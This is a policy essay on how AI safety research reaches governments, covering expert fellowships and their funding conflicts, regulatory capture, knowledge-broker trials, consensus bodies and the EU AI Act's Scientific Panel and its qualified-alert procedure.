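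Placements also teach researchers how government works. Lars Erik Schonander briefed congressional staff on technology for a think tank before he became a fellow with TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), he recalls that it felt odd to recommend policy without having worked in Congress. He then spent a year with a Senate committee, where he helped write proposals for renewing a research programme worth billions of dollars. Victoria Houed, whom TechCongress placed in the Speaker's office, had assumed the loudest members on social media held the power. She found that leadership posts, committee seats and length of service mattered more than good ideas.

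A safety researcher on secondment to a regulator might learn, for example, how strong the evidence has to be before the AI Office can order a company to correct something. Back at her laboratory, she could then design an evaluation whose result the Office could act on.

The Institute for Government cites an evaluation of British policy fellowships that supports some of this. In 2021 the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public research funder, began posting academics to policy bodies for 18 months. The first cohort had 25 fellows, and later, larger schemes brought the total to 111. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton interviewed people involved in the first cohort and found that officials came to trust the fellows enough to bring them problems, and that the fellows could challenge the way a team had always worked. They use the term "structured serendipity" to describe how the scheme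 produced useful, unplanned results by bringing together people who wouldn't normally meet.

Guillot-Wright and Oliver found no such relationships between staffers and researchers in the Research-to-Policy Collaboration (RPC), so the longer contact may well have made the difference. But the ESRC published this evaluation of its own scheme early on and based it on interviews. People who have spent 18 months in a posting have reason to think it worthwhile. Interviews also can't show whether departments with a fellow made better decisions than they would have made without one. Trust also has a drawback, because an official who trusts a colleague may check her advice less carefully.

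Postings cost far more than introductions. A mid-level Horizon fellow costs about $150,000 a year, including a $17,000 stipend for benefits and $3,000 for professional development. The RPC's first pilot cost about $809 per request, valuing the researchers' volunteered time at $100 an hour. At that rate, the money for one fellow would cover about 185 requests a year, or roughly four per working week. The comparison is rough because the pilot is a decade old and the fellow's cost leaves out Horizon's staff and training. Still, it suggests that a posting suits an office that receives technical files every week, and that a matching service is better for one with three or four hard questions a year.

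### When postings go wrong

People who had worked on secondments gave the Institute for Government several reasons why secondments fail. Staff in the host team change, so the person who wanted the secondee may have left before she arrives. Nobody explains the civil service to her, or explains to the officials how to manage an academic. She and the team never agree on a work plan, or they expect different things from each other. Sometimes the team is too busy to supervise her.

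A secondee's role can change considerably after the placement starts. Asiya Khan, an academic at the University of Plymouth, joined a DSIT team that analysed AI risks, then moved to the UK AI Safety Institute after an internal reorganisation. The change did no apparent harm, and technical knowledge of AI was at least as useful in her new post. A secondee with a narrower specialism might have ended up with nothing to do.

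The Institute says these problems are more common when a team arranges a single secondment for itself. It recommends central units like the one at DSIT, which gives fellows an induction, quarterly events and a contact outside their own team. The advice is sensible, but it comes from interviews rather than a comparison of results under the two arrangements.

The advice is harder for an AI regulator to follow. New York's enforcement unit might take one secondee a year, too few to justify a team to support them. Many British departments avoid needing one by taking fellows through schemes that research funders and learned societies already run, and a small regulator could do the same. It would still need someone with time to supervise the fellow, and in the offices that most need technical help, the few technical staff will often be overworked already.

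### The argument about who pays

The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog, objects to how Horizon funds its fellows. In remarks quoted by the Washington Examiner, Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on Congress, described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write rules for its own field, and called this a conflict of interest. POGO is also concerned about outside money in Congress more widely, and in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Stretton includes universities, scientific organisations and think tanks among the sponsors of fellows who work as congressional staff.

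The full argument has more steps than Stretton's remark:

1. An outside funder pays the fellow.
2. The funder wants particular policies.
3. The fellow works on those policies.
4. Her work leans towards what the funder wants.
5. The office therefore decides differently from how it would have decided with neutral help.

Outside funders pay for the Horizon fellowship. Grantable, which compiles American tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest, $11.8 million (39% of the total), came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that the couple also fund, incubated the fellowship and gave it almost $3 million for its first class.

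These funders have views on AI policy. The Examiner links them to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Many of its members fear that badly managed AI could be catastrophic and support limits on exporting advanced chips to China. The funders have also had stakes in the industry. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Donors who fear AI often want rules that would cost AI companies money, so it isn't obvious which way the funders' views and stakes would push a fellow.

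Stretton's description of Horizon's fellows as the industry's staff is too simple. Horizon says it accepts no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs. A conflict of interest remains, because a foundation with strong beliefs about AI can influence an office just as a company can, but the risk to the public is different. An industry-funded fellow might weaken a rule that the public needs, while a foundation-funded fellow might press a small group's view of which risks matter most.

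Some fellows have worked on policies that interest the funders. Horizon says a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls". Another fellow, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, studied how such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. This fellow was working very close to a regulator, since the bureau administers export controls for the Commerce Department, which used them against Anthropic's models in 2026. The Examiner also points to Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign customers for the best chips. His office did not answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

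There is much less evidence that the fellows' work favoured the funders, and Horizon denies that it did. It told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and that host organisations entirely direct the fellows' work. It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

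Because hosts direct the work, a donor is unlikely to be able to tell a fellow what to write. This protection is weaker when the host can't judge the advice it gets, which is often why it wanted a fellow. Not screening for ideology also doesn't guarantee a balanced group, because applicants select themselves. Suppose that half of all qualified experts favour strict chip controls, but 70% of Horizon's applicants do because they heard of the fellowship through effective altruist friends. If Horizon chose 20 applicants at random, it would place about 14 supporters of strict controls in Washington offices instead of 10, without having screened anyone for ideology. These figures are invented, but Horizon could find the real ones with an anonymous survey of its applicants.

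Even a fellow who shares a funder's views may not change what her host decides. Hosts also choose fellows, and a senator who already wants chip controls will look for somebody who can draft them. The fellow may then improve the drafting of his bill without changing its aim. So critics have shown that a conflict of interest exists, but not that Horizon's money changed a decision. The conflict is enough to justify disclosure and some limits on fellows' work.

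### Company money and company staff

The same steps help sort out cases that directly involve AI companies. According to the UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, Meta gave $1 million for a cohort of AI specialists to spend a year working for government, through the Alan Turing Institute. The fellows named in January 2026 came from universities and the Turing Institute itself. They are to build open-source tools, including models that analyse images and videos so councils can decide which transport repairs to do first.

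Meta has interests in AI policy, and its money is easier to trace to these fellows than a foundation's grant is to a Horizon fellow. But ranking road repairs has little to do with the rules Meta must obey, so the argument mostly fails at the third step. A milder concern is that Meta, which has released many of its models openly, gains if governments get used to open-source AI. It also gains some goodwill in the department that makes AI policy. The conflict would be much more serious if the same money paid for DSIT's Frontier AI Fellow.

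Stretton's words fit a scheme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, better than they fit Horizon. The AAAS ran a "rapid response" cohort of six AI fellows in Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to a press report copied on belfry.rip. Companies that Congress might regulate therefore helped pay for staff who advise it on AI. The AAAS acted as an intermediary, and the five sponsors may disagree on some questions, but they would probably all oppose strict liability for harm caused by AI.

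Staff who move between developers and testing institutes raise a related problem even when no outside party pays them. Somebody who leaves a company for government may still own its shares, have friends there or hope to return. Zwetsloot, who worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor, defended fellows from big AI companies by saying that some are quite critical of their former employers. That is a fair point about loyalty, but a critic of one company may be too kind to its rivals.

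A possible future job is a harder conflict of interest to manage than a past one. An evaluator who expects to apply to a company next year has a reason not to annoy it this year, even if she owns no shares in it. Many of Reich's colleagues at the US institute could have taken an industry job at any time. When a colleague thanked staff at a team retreat for giving up better-paid work in industry, Reich answered that government service was far more important than working for a start-up.

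Testing institutes can't fine developers or withdraw their models, but a friendly evaluator could still favour a company in less visible ways, such as choosing an easier test or describing a weakness mildly. The institutes also need developers' consent to see unreleased models, so every evaluator has some reason to keep the companies content, whatever her career plans. Reich thought the companies wanted testing in any case, because it let them claim that someone else was checking their work.

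### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Rewards such as future jobs are one cause, but capture can also happen without them, when officials learn about an industry only from the people in it and gradually adopt their assumptions. Capture is a lasting condition of an institution, so one fellow with a conflict of interest does not amount to capture, though many in the same office might.

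Most of the evidence on capture in AI policy concerns companies' opportunity to influence policymakers. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. When congressional staff lack technical knowledge, company-sponsored briefings fill the gap. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts and a commercial interest in the rules for selling chips.

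None of this shows that capture has happened. To show that, someone would have to find a series of decisions that favoured the industry against the evidence, and establish that officials with independent advice would have decided differently. AI regulators have made few decisions so far, partly because their powers are new.

The lobbying figures matter for the dispute about Horizon because an office that refuses an outside-funded fellow may not get neutral advice instead. The four companies spent $48.5 million on lobbying in one year, compared with about $10 million a year in recorded grants to Horizon. Much of Google's and Meta's spending had nothing to do with AI, but companies still have far more money for reaching Congress than Horizon does. Taking a Horizon fellow probably makes a typical congressional office less dependent on companies and more dependent on a few foundations. I expect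 most offices would benefit, as long as they know who funds the fellow.

### Which safeguards help

| Problem | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An outside funder pays the fellow | The public body pays her, or reimburses her employer | Government salaries deter some experts |
| The funder wants particular policies | Several donors with different views, and no gifts tied to policy aims | Donors may share an outlook without stating an aim |
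| The fellow works on those policies | She stays off files that affect her funder or employer | Hard to apply to a funder with broad aims |
| Her work leans the funder's way | An expert with different funding checks important advice | Small offices may have no second expert |
| She has worked, or hopes to work, for a developer | She sells her shares and waits before joining a company she has examined | Long waits put off people with few possible employers |

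Disclosure would help with several of these problems, but it can fail, as it has in Congress. The Senate requires offices to report how much each fellow earns and who pays. POGO's *Congress Needs More Transparency to Reduce Industry Influence* reviewed more than 2,000 of these forms and concluded that senators did not follow the rules consistently and that several fellowships looked like conflicts of interest. The House had no such requirement. Fellows are not supposed to work on matters that concern the industry paying them, but POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* found some doing work directly related to their funders.

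POGO's findings show that a disclosure rule achieves little when nobody checks the forms, though they cover fellowships in every field, and an apparent conflict doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. A form that lists Horizon as the payer would also leave out Good Ventures, so a useful disclosure rule has to cover an intermediary's donors.

Keeping fellows off certain subjects works best when the funder is a company. If a developer lends an employee to an office, the office can easily keep that person off files about the developer and its rivals. A foundation concerned with AI risk in general has no specific files to bar its fellows from, and barring them from every policy it cares about would leave an AI specialist with almost nothing to do. For these fellows, a second opinion from someone with different funding is more practical, and the office needs it only when the fellow's advice would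 decide the matter.

The most complete remedy is for public bodies to employ their own experts. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs permanent in-house expertise. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reports that Moran is recruiting an AI fellow to his own staff for the next Congress, apparently the first time a representative has directly hired someone to work only on AI.

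A regulator with access to developers' confidential files should pay its own experts if it can, rather than accept free ones. A $150,000 salary is small compared with the damage a wrong decision about a frontier model could do, and a company that lost a case would point out that someone else had paid the regulator's adviser. If the regulator can't afford the salary, DSIT's arrangement is a reasonable alternative when the experts are academics, because the public pays most of the cost. It works less well for people from AI companies, whose employers would still pay much of their salary while they advised the government.

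## Brokerage by intermediaries

Even a regulator that employs its own experts will have too few to keep up with all the research on AI safety. A broker can follow the research for these experts and pass on the parts they need. The staff of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration (RPC) became brokers by accident, while other organisations take on the role deliberately. Several teams have tested brokers in randomised trials, mostly in health.

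### What a broker does that a matchmaker does not

A broker starts work before an official asks a question, while a matchmaker waits for the question and then finds somebody to answer it. Suppose the AI Office must decide by March how developers should test their monitors. In January the broker notices the deadline and asks the officials what they will have to settle. She reads forty papers and picks the six that bear on the decision. She tells the officials that two research groups disagree about how far anyone can trust a model's written reasoning. She then rewrites the findings as three options, with the evidence for each. After the decision she tells the researchers that the officials wanted a test that takes a week to run, which nobody had.

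*Exploring the function and effectiveness of knowledge brokers* (Bornbaum, Kornas and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 22 studies of brokers in health settings and found that some brokers turned gaps in policy into questions researchers could study. Matching services seldom do this. It could be especially useful in AI, where the research an official needs often doesn't exist yet.

*A description of a knowledge broker role* (Dobbins, Robeson and colleagues, 2009) describes a broker's daily work, drawing on a journal she kept while serving 30 Canadian public health departments. She began by assessing how much authority her contact in each department had, which databases the staff could open, and whether their managers cared about research. She subscribed to journal alerts, contacted every department at least once a month, and offered each a one- or two-day visit. During visits, she often sat in on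 planning meetings and taught staff how to judge the quality of a study.

Intermediaries can also help by spotting decisions early. On the funding site Manifund, the consultancy Future Matters asked for €250,000 to spend 18 months helping officials who were preparing AI summits or laws. It planned to pick two or three decisions a year and support the officials before and during each one, at a cost of roughly €55,000 to €85,000 per decision. The applicants acknowledged that they might build relationships too slowly to help in time.

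### Turning an evaluation report into a two-page brief

In an invented example, a laboratory gives a new AI model 40 hacking tasks on mock company networks. The model completes 14 of them (35%), while its predecessor completed six (15%). The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can complete half of such tasks. The laboratory's report is 60 pages long, and an AI Office official has until Friday to advise on whether to demand the safeguards now.

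The shortest accurate summary is that the model scored 35%, below the threshold of 50%. An official who read only that would probably leave the developer alone. But the full report contains several facts that she needs:

| | What the full report contains | What the brief must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Only 40 tasks, so the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 50% | The model may already be at the threshold |
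| Time limit | Two hours per task; with 20 hours, the model completed six of a set of ten tasks instead of three | More time doubled the score on these tasks |
| Version tested | The model without its safeguards | The score measures ability, not what the public could get the model to do |
| Not tested | Networks with human defenders | Real attacks could be harder than the test |

The first two rows make the model look more dangerous than the 35% figure alone does, and the fourth makes it look less dangerous. A broker who kept only one kind of caveat would bias the decision without writing anything false.

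A good two-page brief might open like this: "The model completed 14 of 40 hacking tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. It did much better with more time. It may already have reached the developer's threshold, but nobody has tried it on a defended network." The rest could explain the test conditions and set out three options: accept the developer's position, ask for a longer test, or demand the safeguards now. The brief should also name a researcher the official can call.

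In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (2025), Kevin Wei, a fellow at the think tank RAND, gives similar advice to people who test models. He says a score means little until the evaluator ties it to a specific risk and to something officials can do about it. He also warns that a series of small increases can add up to a large one without alarming anybody, which is a good reason to keep the previous model's score in the brief.

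The brief leaves out the task descriptions, the scoring rules and the transcripts of what the model did. This is usually harmless, but suppose the transcripts show that in eight of its 26 failures the model found a way into the network and then failed because of a faulty tool in the test set-up. If those eight count as successes, the score rises to 22 out of 40, or 55%, which is over the threshold. A broker who had read only the executive summary would miss this. A broker for an AI regulator therefore needs to be able to read transcripts, or to know someone who will read them at short notice.

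### SCOPE: timely briefs for state legislators

The SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement (SCOPE), designed by the Penn State team behind the RPC, consists of the parts of brokerage that need the fewest resources: choosing timely evidence, rewriting it and sending it out. The team considered a subject timely when several legislative offices asked the RPC about it. A researcher then wrote a factsheet of one or two pages, and the team emailed it to legislators in her name so that they could reply to her directly.

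Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tested this on US state legislators who sat on health committees. They randomly assigned 3,034 legislators to receive the emails and 1,016 to receive none. The first group and their staff got up to 75 emails over about a year from spring 2020, on the pandemic and on problems it affected, such as drug overdoses and violence. The team then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for roughly 200 phrases that suggest research, such as "data shows".

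Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more posts with research language (95% interval 4% to 48%, p = 0.02). The absolute effect is small. Scott and colleagues estimate 789 extra posts in total, or about one for every four legislators over 16 months. About 70% of the legislators wrote no posts with research language.

The measure is also loose. Around 70% of the counted posts in the email group contained research-based concepts, such as "risk factors" or "disparities", which a legislator can use without having read a study. Posts using the language of data and statistics rose by 67%. Posts about producing new research fell by 31% according to the abstract but 69% according to the results table. The team did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a post that misquoted a factsheet would still have counted as a success.

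Because the control group received nothing, the trial can't show that SCOPE's timely factsheets work better than an ordinary newsletter. It suggests that most of the effect came from reading the factsheets rather than talking with their authors. Each factsheet led on average to two substantive exchanges between its author and an office, so 75 factsheets would have produced about 150 exchanges among some 3,000 legislators.

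SCOPE's outcome, the use of evidence in posts, doesn't transfer to AI regulators, whose officials use evidence in information requests and orders, but its way of choosing topics could. If enforcement staff in New York and California both ask how to tell a serious AI incident from a minor one, that question is timely, and one brief could serve them both.

### The Canadian trial of knowledge brokers

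Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009), in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*, ran a tougher test, because they compared brokers with cheaper ways of delivering the same evidence. They invited all 141 public health departments in Canada, and 108 took part. The evidence came from seven systematic reviews on how to promote healthy body weight in children. For one year, 2005, each group of 36 departments received a different service:

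1. The first group could use an online library that held the reviews with short summaries.
2. The second group had the library and also received seven weekly emails, each pointing the responsible manager to one review.
3. The third group had the library, the emails and a broker.

The main outcome was managers' rating, on a scale from one to seven, of how much research had influenced a recent decision. All three groups reported some improvement, and the differences between them were not significant (p < 0.45). The second outcome was how many of 11 well-supported policies and programmes each department was running. Only the email group improved on this measure, gaining 1.67 policies relative to the library group (95% interval 0.37 to 2.97), while the broker group did no better than the library group.

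This is odd, because the broker group got the same emails. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the broker's other activities may have diluted the message, or that teaching staff to appraise research slowed their decisions. The result could also be due to chance, since the email group happened to start about one policy behind the others, and groups that start low by luck tend to rise later. By the end it was running about 6.9 policies per department, compared with 6.2 in the library group and 6.1 in the broker group, which is a modest lead given that the trial is often taken to favour the email method.

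Brokers did seem to help some departments. The broker group gained the most policies where managers rated their organisation's interest in research at four out of seven, but it may have lost some where they rated it at six, while the email group gained. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.03) but fragile. The team had predicted that departments with little interest in research would gain less. It also tested several organisational characteristics, and found no significant differences when it put more than one into the model together.

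The trial had practical problems too. Only 88 departments completed the final survey, and in 30% of departments the person who answered it had not answered the first one. About 30% of the departments with a broker used her little or not at all. She had about 220 working days a year for 30 departments, or roughly seven days each, including preparation and travel. A broker who worked for a single AI regulator could give it thirty times as much attention, so the null result is weak evidence about that arrangement.

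Later work has not strengthened the case for brokers. In *Effectiveness of knowledge brokering and recommendation dissemination*, Sarkies, Robins and colleagues (2021) tried to persuade hospital managers in Australia and New Zealand to change their weekend staffing of physiotherapists and similar professionals. They randomised 45 groups of hospitals, containing 833 wards, to a broker who worked mainly by webinar, to written recommendations alone, or to neither. They measured actual staffing, and so tested for a changed decision, the fourth step of the results chain. None of the 14 hospital groups with a broker adopted the recommendations even partly, while three of the 16 that received only the document adopted them in part. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Bornbaum and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, found that only two measured results with acceptable rigour, and judged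 the evidence inconclusive.

For an AI regulator, it is therefore sensible to start with the cheap service, a short, targeted brief sent to the right official when a decision is due. Having a broker spend months building relationships is riskier. It seems most likely to help in an office that isn't used to technical research, such as a new enforcement unit staffed mainly by lawyers.

### Who brokers AI safety research

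State testing institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute are brokers inside government. Unlike most outsiders, their staff can see unreleased models and hear early what ministers are about to decide. But they produce much of the evidence they pass on, so their colleagues may not notice if they give their own tests too much weight.

The International AI Safety Report serves all governments at once. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) says that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts in writing the 2025 edition, and that 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN nominated the members of its advisory panel. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and one of the 96, calls the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. It selects evidence and sets out where experts disagree, but its writers can't tailor it to one regulator's decision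 in a particular week. More than a hundred people spent many months producing it.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, holds events where researchers and policy specialists meet. Wei gave his advice at one in Washington in 2025, then took questions at office hours. Events like this mainly teach researchers what officials need. If evaluators learn to report time limits and untested conditions clearly, brokers have less to fix in their reports later.

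The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) trains individuals to do the brokering themselves. Its *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* runs from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027 and takes about five hours a week. Fellows receive $5,000, a mentor and introductions to officials. Unlike placement fellows, they don't work in a government office. Each fellow writes a policy memo with a plan for reaching the people who could carry it out. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) describes six memos published by the first group of AI safety fellows, on subjects that included AI in nuclear command systems and a national centre for AI reliability. One of those fellows, Matteo Pistillo, already did similar work at Apollo Research, where he turns technical findings on evaluations into policy advice.

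In February 2026 the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, invited entries to a competition for decision-ready policy advice based on forecasts. It has since published five forecasts and 29 policy submissions. Its organiser complains that most AI safety policy work reviews technical risks and ends with vague suggestions, which an official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation can't use. The organiser claims great success from skipping the early stages and giving decision-makers a finished draft, even of legislation. The evidence for this is the organiser's own experience. The Swift Centre plans to help the best entrants reach decision-makers. Whether any official then acts on an entry will be a better test of the competition than the number of submissions.

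A finished draft saves an overworked official a lot of time. It also hides more of the writer's choices than a brief with three options does, because the official never sees the alternatives.

### Can a broker be neutral?

Ideally, a broker supplies evidence and leaves the decision to officials. The RPC's rule against pressing for a particular bill is meant to keep brokers in this role. But a broker still judges what matters when picking six papers out of forty or choosing which of next month's decisions deserve a brief.

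Wei recommends testing the capabilities most likely to make officials act, even if these are not the most worrying ones in isolation. That makes sense for an evaluator who wants results, since officials can do little with a finding that falls outside their powers. But if every evaluator did this, officials would hear most about dangers the law already covers, such as biological weapons, and least about new dangers that no law covers yet. They might then conclude that the new dangers were less serious.

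How a broker presents an issue also affects whether legislators engage with it. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff sent about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails about AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Each email contained factual information, a story, or only a description of the think tank sending it. The stories included the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match, and the growing competition between the United States and China. The published paper, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), reports that facts raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Engagement meant clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar, so this is evidence about attention, not policy. Ethical and economic framings did equally well. A broker can therefore get legislators'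 attention with either kind of subject, but she can't judge from their response which subject deserved it.

These choices matter more in AI safety than in child health because experts disagree so widely about the size of the risks. Bommasani notes that some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others see it as an important but normal technology. A broker in the first camp would treat a model's progress at AI research as urgent news, one in the second might leave it out, and both could honestly defend their choice.

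Several AI intermediaries don't claim to be neutral. Future Matters said it would foster relationships with "AI safety-focused insiders" and look for ways to connect officials' motives with AI safety. FAS fellows promote their own proposals, and the one with the best memo and advocacy plan may win an extra $1,000. Advocates can be useful brokers because they work hard and know the subject, but officials need to know that they are hearing from an advocate. As with fellows paid by outside funders, this disclosure is not enough, because officials who know an advocate's views and can discount her recommendations still may not learn of papers she leaves out.

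Brokers should say how they chose the evidence in a brief, list the main studies they left out, and separate findings from recommendations. They should also ask an expert who disagrees with them about the risks to read the brief before it goes to the regulator. For an important decision, the regulator can commission two briefs from people with opposed views, which takes a few days of work.

Reporting disagreement can also mislead officials. If 19 out of 20 experts think a test is sound and the broker quotes one from each side, the official will think the field is evenly split. The broker should state in the brief roughly how many experts hold each view, though this is hard because researchers in the field rarely collect such numbers.

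### Consensus bodies

Brokers would need to exercise less of this judgement if some body established what AI researchers agree on. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, do this. More than 16,000 people attended it in 2024, and he argues that no other venue has the same standing among both scientists and outsiders. He suggests starting with three pilots: a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of members before and after.

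One proposed model for this brokerage is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its authors reach agreement by discussion, not by vote. Where they can't agree, they report the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. Governments edit the summary line by line, which gives them a stake in the text, but scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

One of his suggested subjects, which tests of AI models are valid, is directly relevant to the AI Office. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but nobody has settled what the state of the art is. A developer and the Office could each find a respected scientist to support their reading. A statement from thousands of researchers would make that dispute much shorter. Another suggested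 subject is thresholds, such as the Biden administration's requirement to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Researchers disagree on whether computing power is a good guide to risk.

Bommasani expects many members to object that policy is not the conference's business, and replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too deeply. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed at first, and that people who dispute the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

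Industry influence is a harder problem than he acknowledges. AI companies help fund NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend and lead it. He thinks the conference can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review, where a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper. But a statement on thresholds would affect every large AI company at once, and if all their employees stepped aside, the working group would lose many of the people who know the most about frontier models.

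Consensus can also hide the extreme risks that a safety regulator most needs to hear about. Bommasani acknowledges that critics of the IPCC make this complaint, and that AI experts disagree most about these risks. Suppose eight experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and two put it at 10%. The typical answer is 0.1%, and a consensus statement would probably settle near it, but the average is about 2%, some twenty times higher. An official deciding how much protection to require should know that two of the ten gave the higher figure. A consensus body for AI would have to publish the spread of opinion along with the agreed view.

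Slowness would also limit its use. The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years. NeurIPS meets annually, and a yearly statement might keep up with questions such as which kinds of test are valid, but it would come too late for an official who has to judge one company's test results within days.

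## The EU Scientific Panel of independent AI experts

The AI Office has its own panel of 60 outside experts, so it doesn't have to wait for a consensus statement. The AI Act created this Scientific Panel to advise the Office on general-purpose AI models and gave it a legal right to warn the Office about a dangerous one. Few links between safety researchers and government are this direct, since the officials who receive the advice can fine a developer or take its model off the market.

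The panel also provides a list of experts who have declared their interests and signed confidentiality agreements before any question arrives. A matching service for a regulator would lack such a list.

### Who sits on it

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the Commission to set up the panel and to choose members for their up-to-date technical knowledge. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's working rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, two months before its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models began.

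Members serve 24-month terms, renewable by the Commission, as individuals and not as delegates of their employers. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience, as well as expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, offensive hacking, developers' own security and the measurement of computing power. Qualified applicants who are not selected go on a reserve list.

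At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of an EU member state, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of those countries should have at least one member, if it has a suitable applicant, and none can have more than three. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

Of the 60 members on the European Commission's published list, 49 count towards the four-fifths rule, one more than the minimum. All 27 EU countries have a member, and seven have three. The rule is based on nationality, not on where people work. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a German research centre, has three researchers on the panel, but none of them counts towards the four-fifths because they are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Mantas Mazeika counts as Lithuanian but works for the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit,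 which announced his appointment (CAIS, 2026).

Most members are academics. The panel recommends its own chair and vice-chair, and the Commission appoints them. Members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës, who runs the think tank The Future Society, as vice-chair. Cambridge is unusually well represented. The chair and two other members work at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the university says two more used to belong to the centre.

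Several members come from organisations that evaluate AI models. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. They are probably among the members best able to judge whether a developer's test was sound, but rules on independence are hardest to apply to them because organisations like theirs need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

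### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. It has six stages:

1. Grounds. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is as capable or as influential.
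2. Start. Members can begin work on an alert whenever they like, without a request from the AI Office. If at least three members want a hearing with outside experts or companies, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise one.
3. Vote. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.
4. Contents. The alert must give the panel's reasons, the relevant facts and contact details for the developer. The panel sends it through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it.
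5. Response. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it decides not to, it must close the alert.
6. Powers. If the Office acts, it can demand information, evaluate the model itself or request measures from the developer. It must first inform the AI Board, where national governments are represented. A panel member then advises the Commission on the measures as *rapporteur*, the person in charge of a task, with two other members as contributors. The Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

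The Office can restart the two-week limit by asking for more information, because the limit runs from the day the alert is complete and a request makes the alert incomplete until the panel replies. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the Office asks a question on 12 March and the panel replies on 26 March, the deadline moves from 15 March to 9 April. The Office could then move it again by asking another question.

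The Implementing Regulation also doesn't require the Office to explain why it closes an alert. This is odd, because it does require the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company documents or a national authority's request for help.

An alert probably matters more because it forces a decision than because it opens up powers. The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, and no public alert came before them. Officials with too many files can put off dealing with a worrying model, but an alert requires them to act on it or close the matter.

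### Evidence for an alert

A panel member with concerns about a model may at first have only public evidence. The panel can start an alert on its own, but to see confidential company documents it has to ask the AI Office, which decides whether the Commission should demand them from the developer. Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can make this request, and a third of the panel (20 members) must authorise it. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run the secretariat.

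If the Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors can read the documents, and only for a limited time. With two contributors, the other 57 members would vote on an alert without seeing some of the evidence for it. Most would rely on three colleagues' judgement of, say, whether a developer's test of its monitor was sound. Restricting access limits leaks, but it makes the choice of those three people very important.

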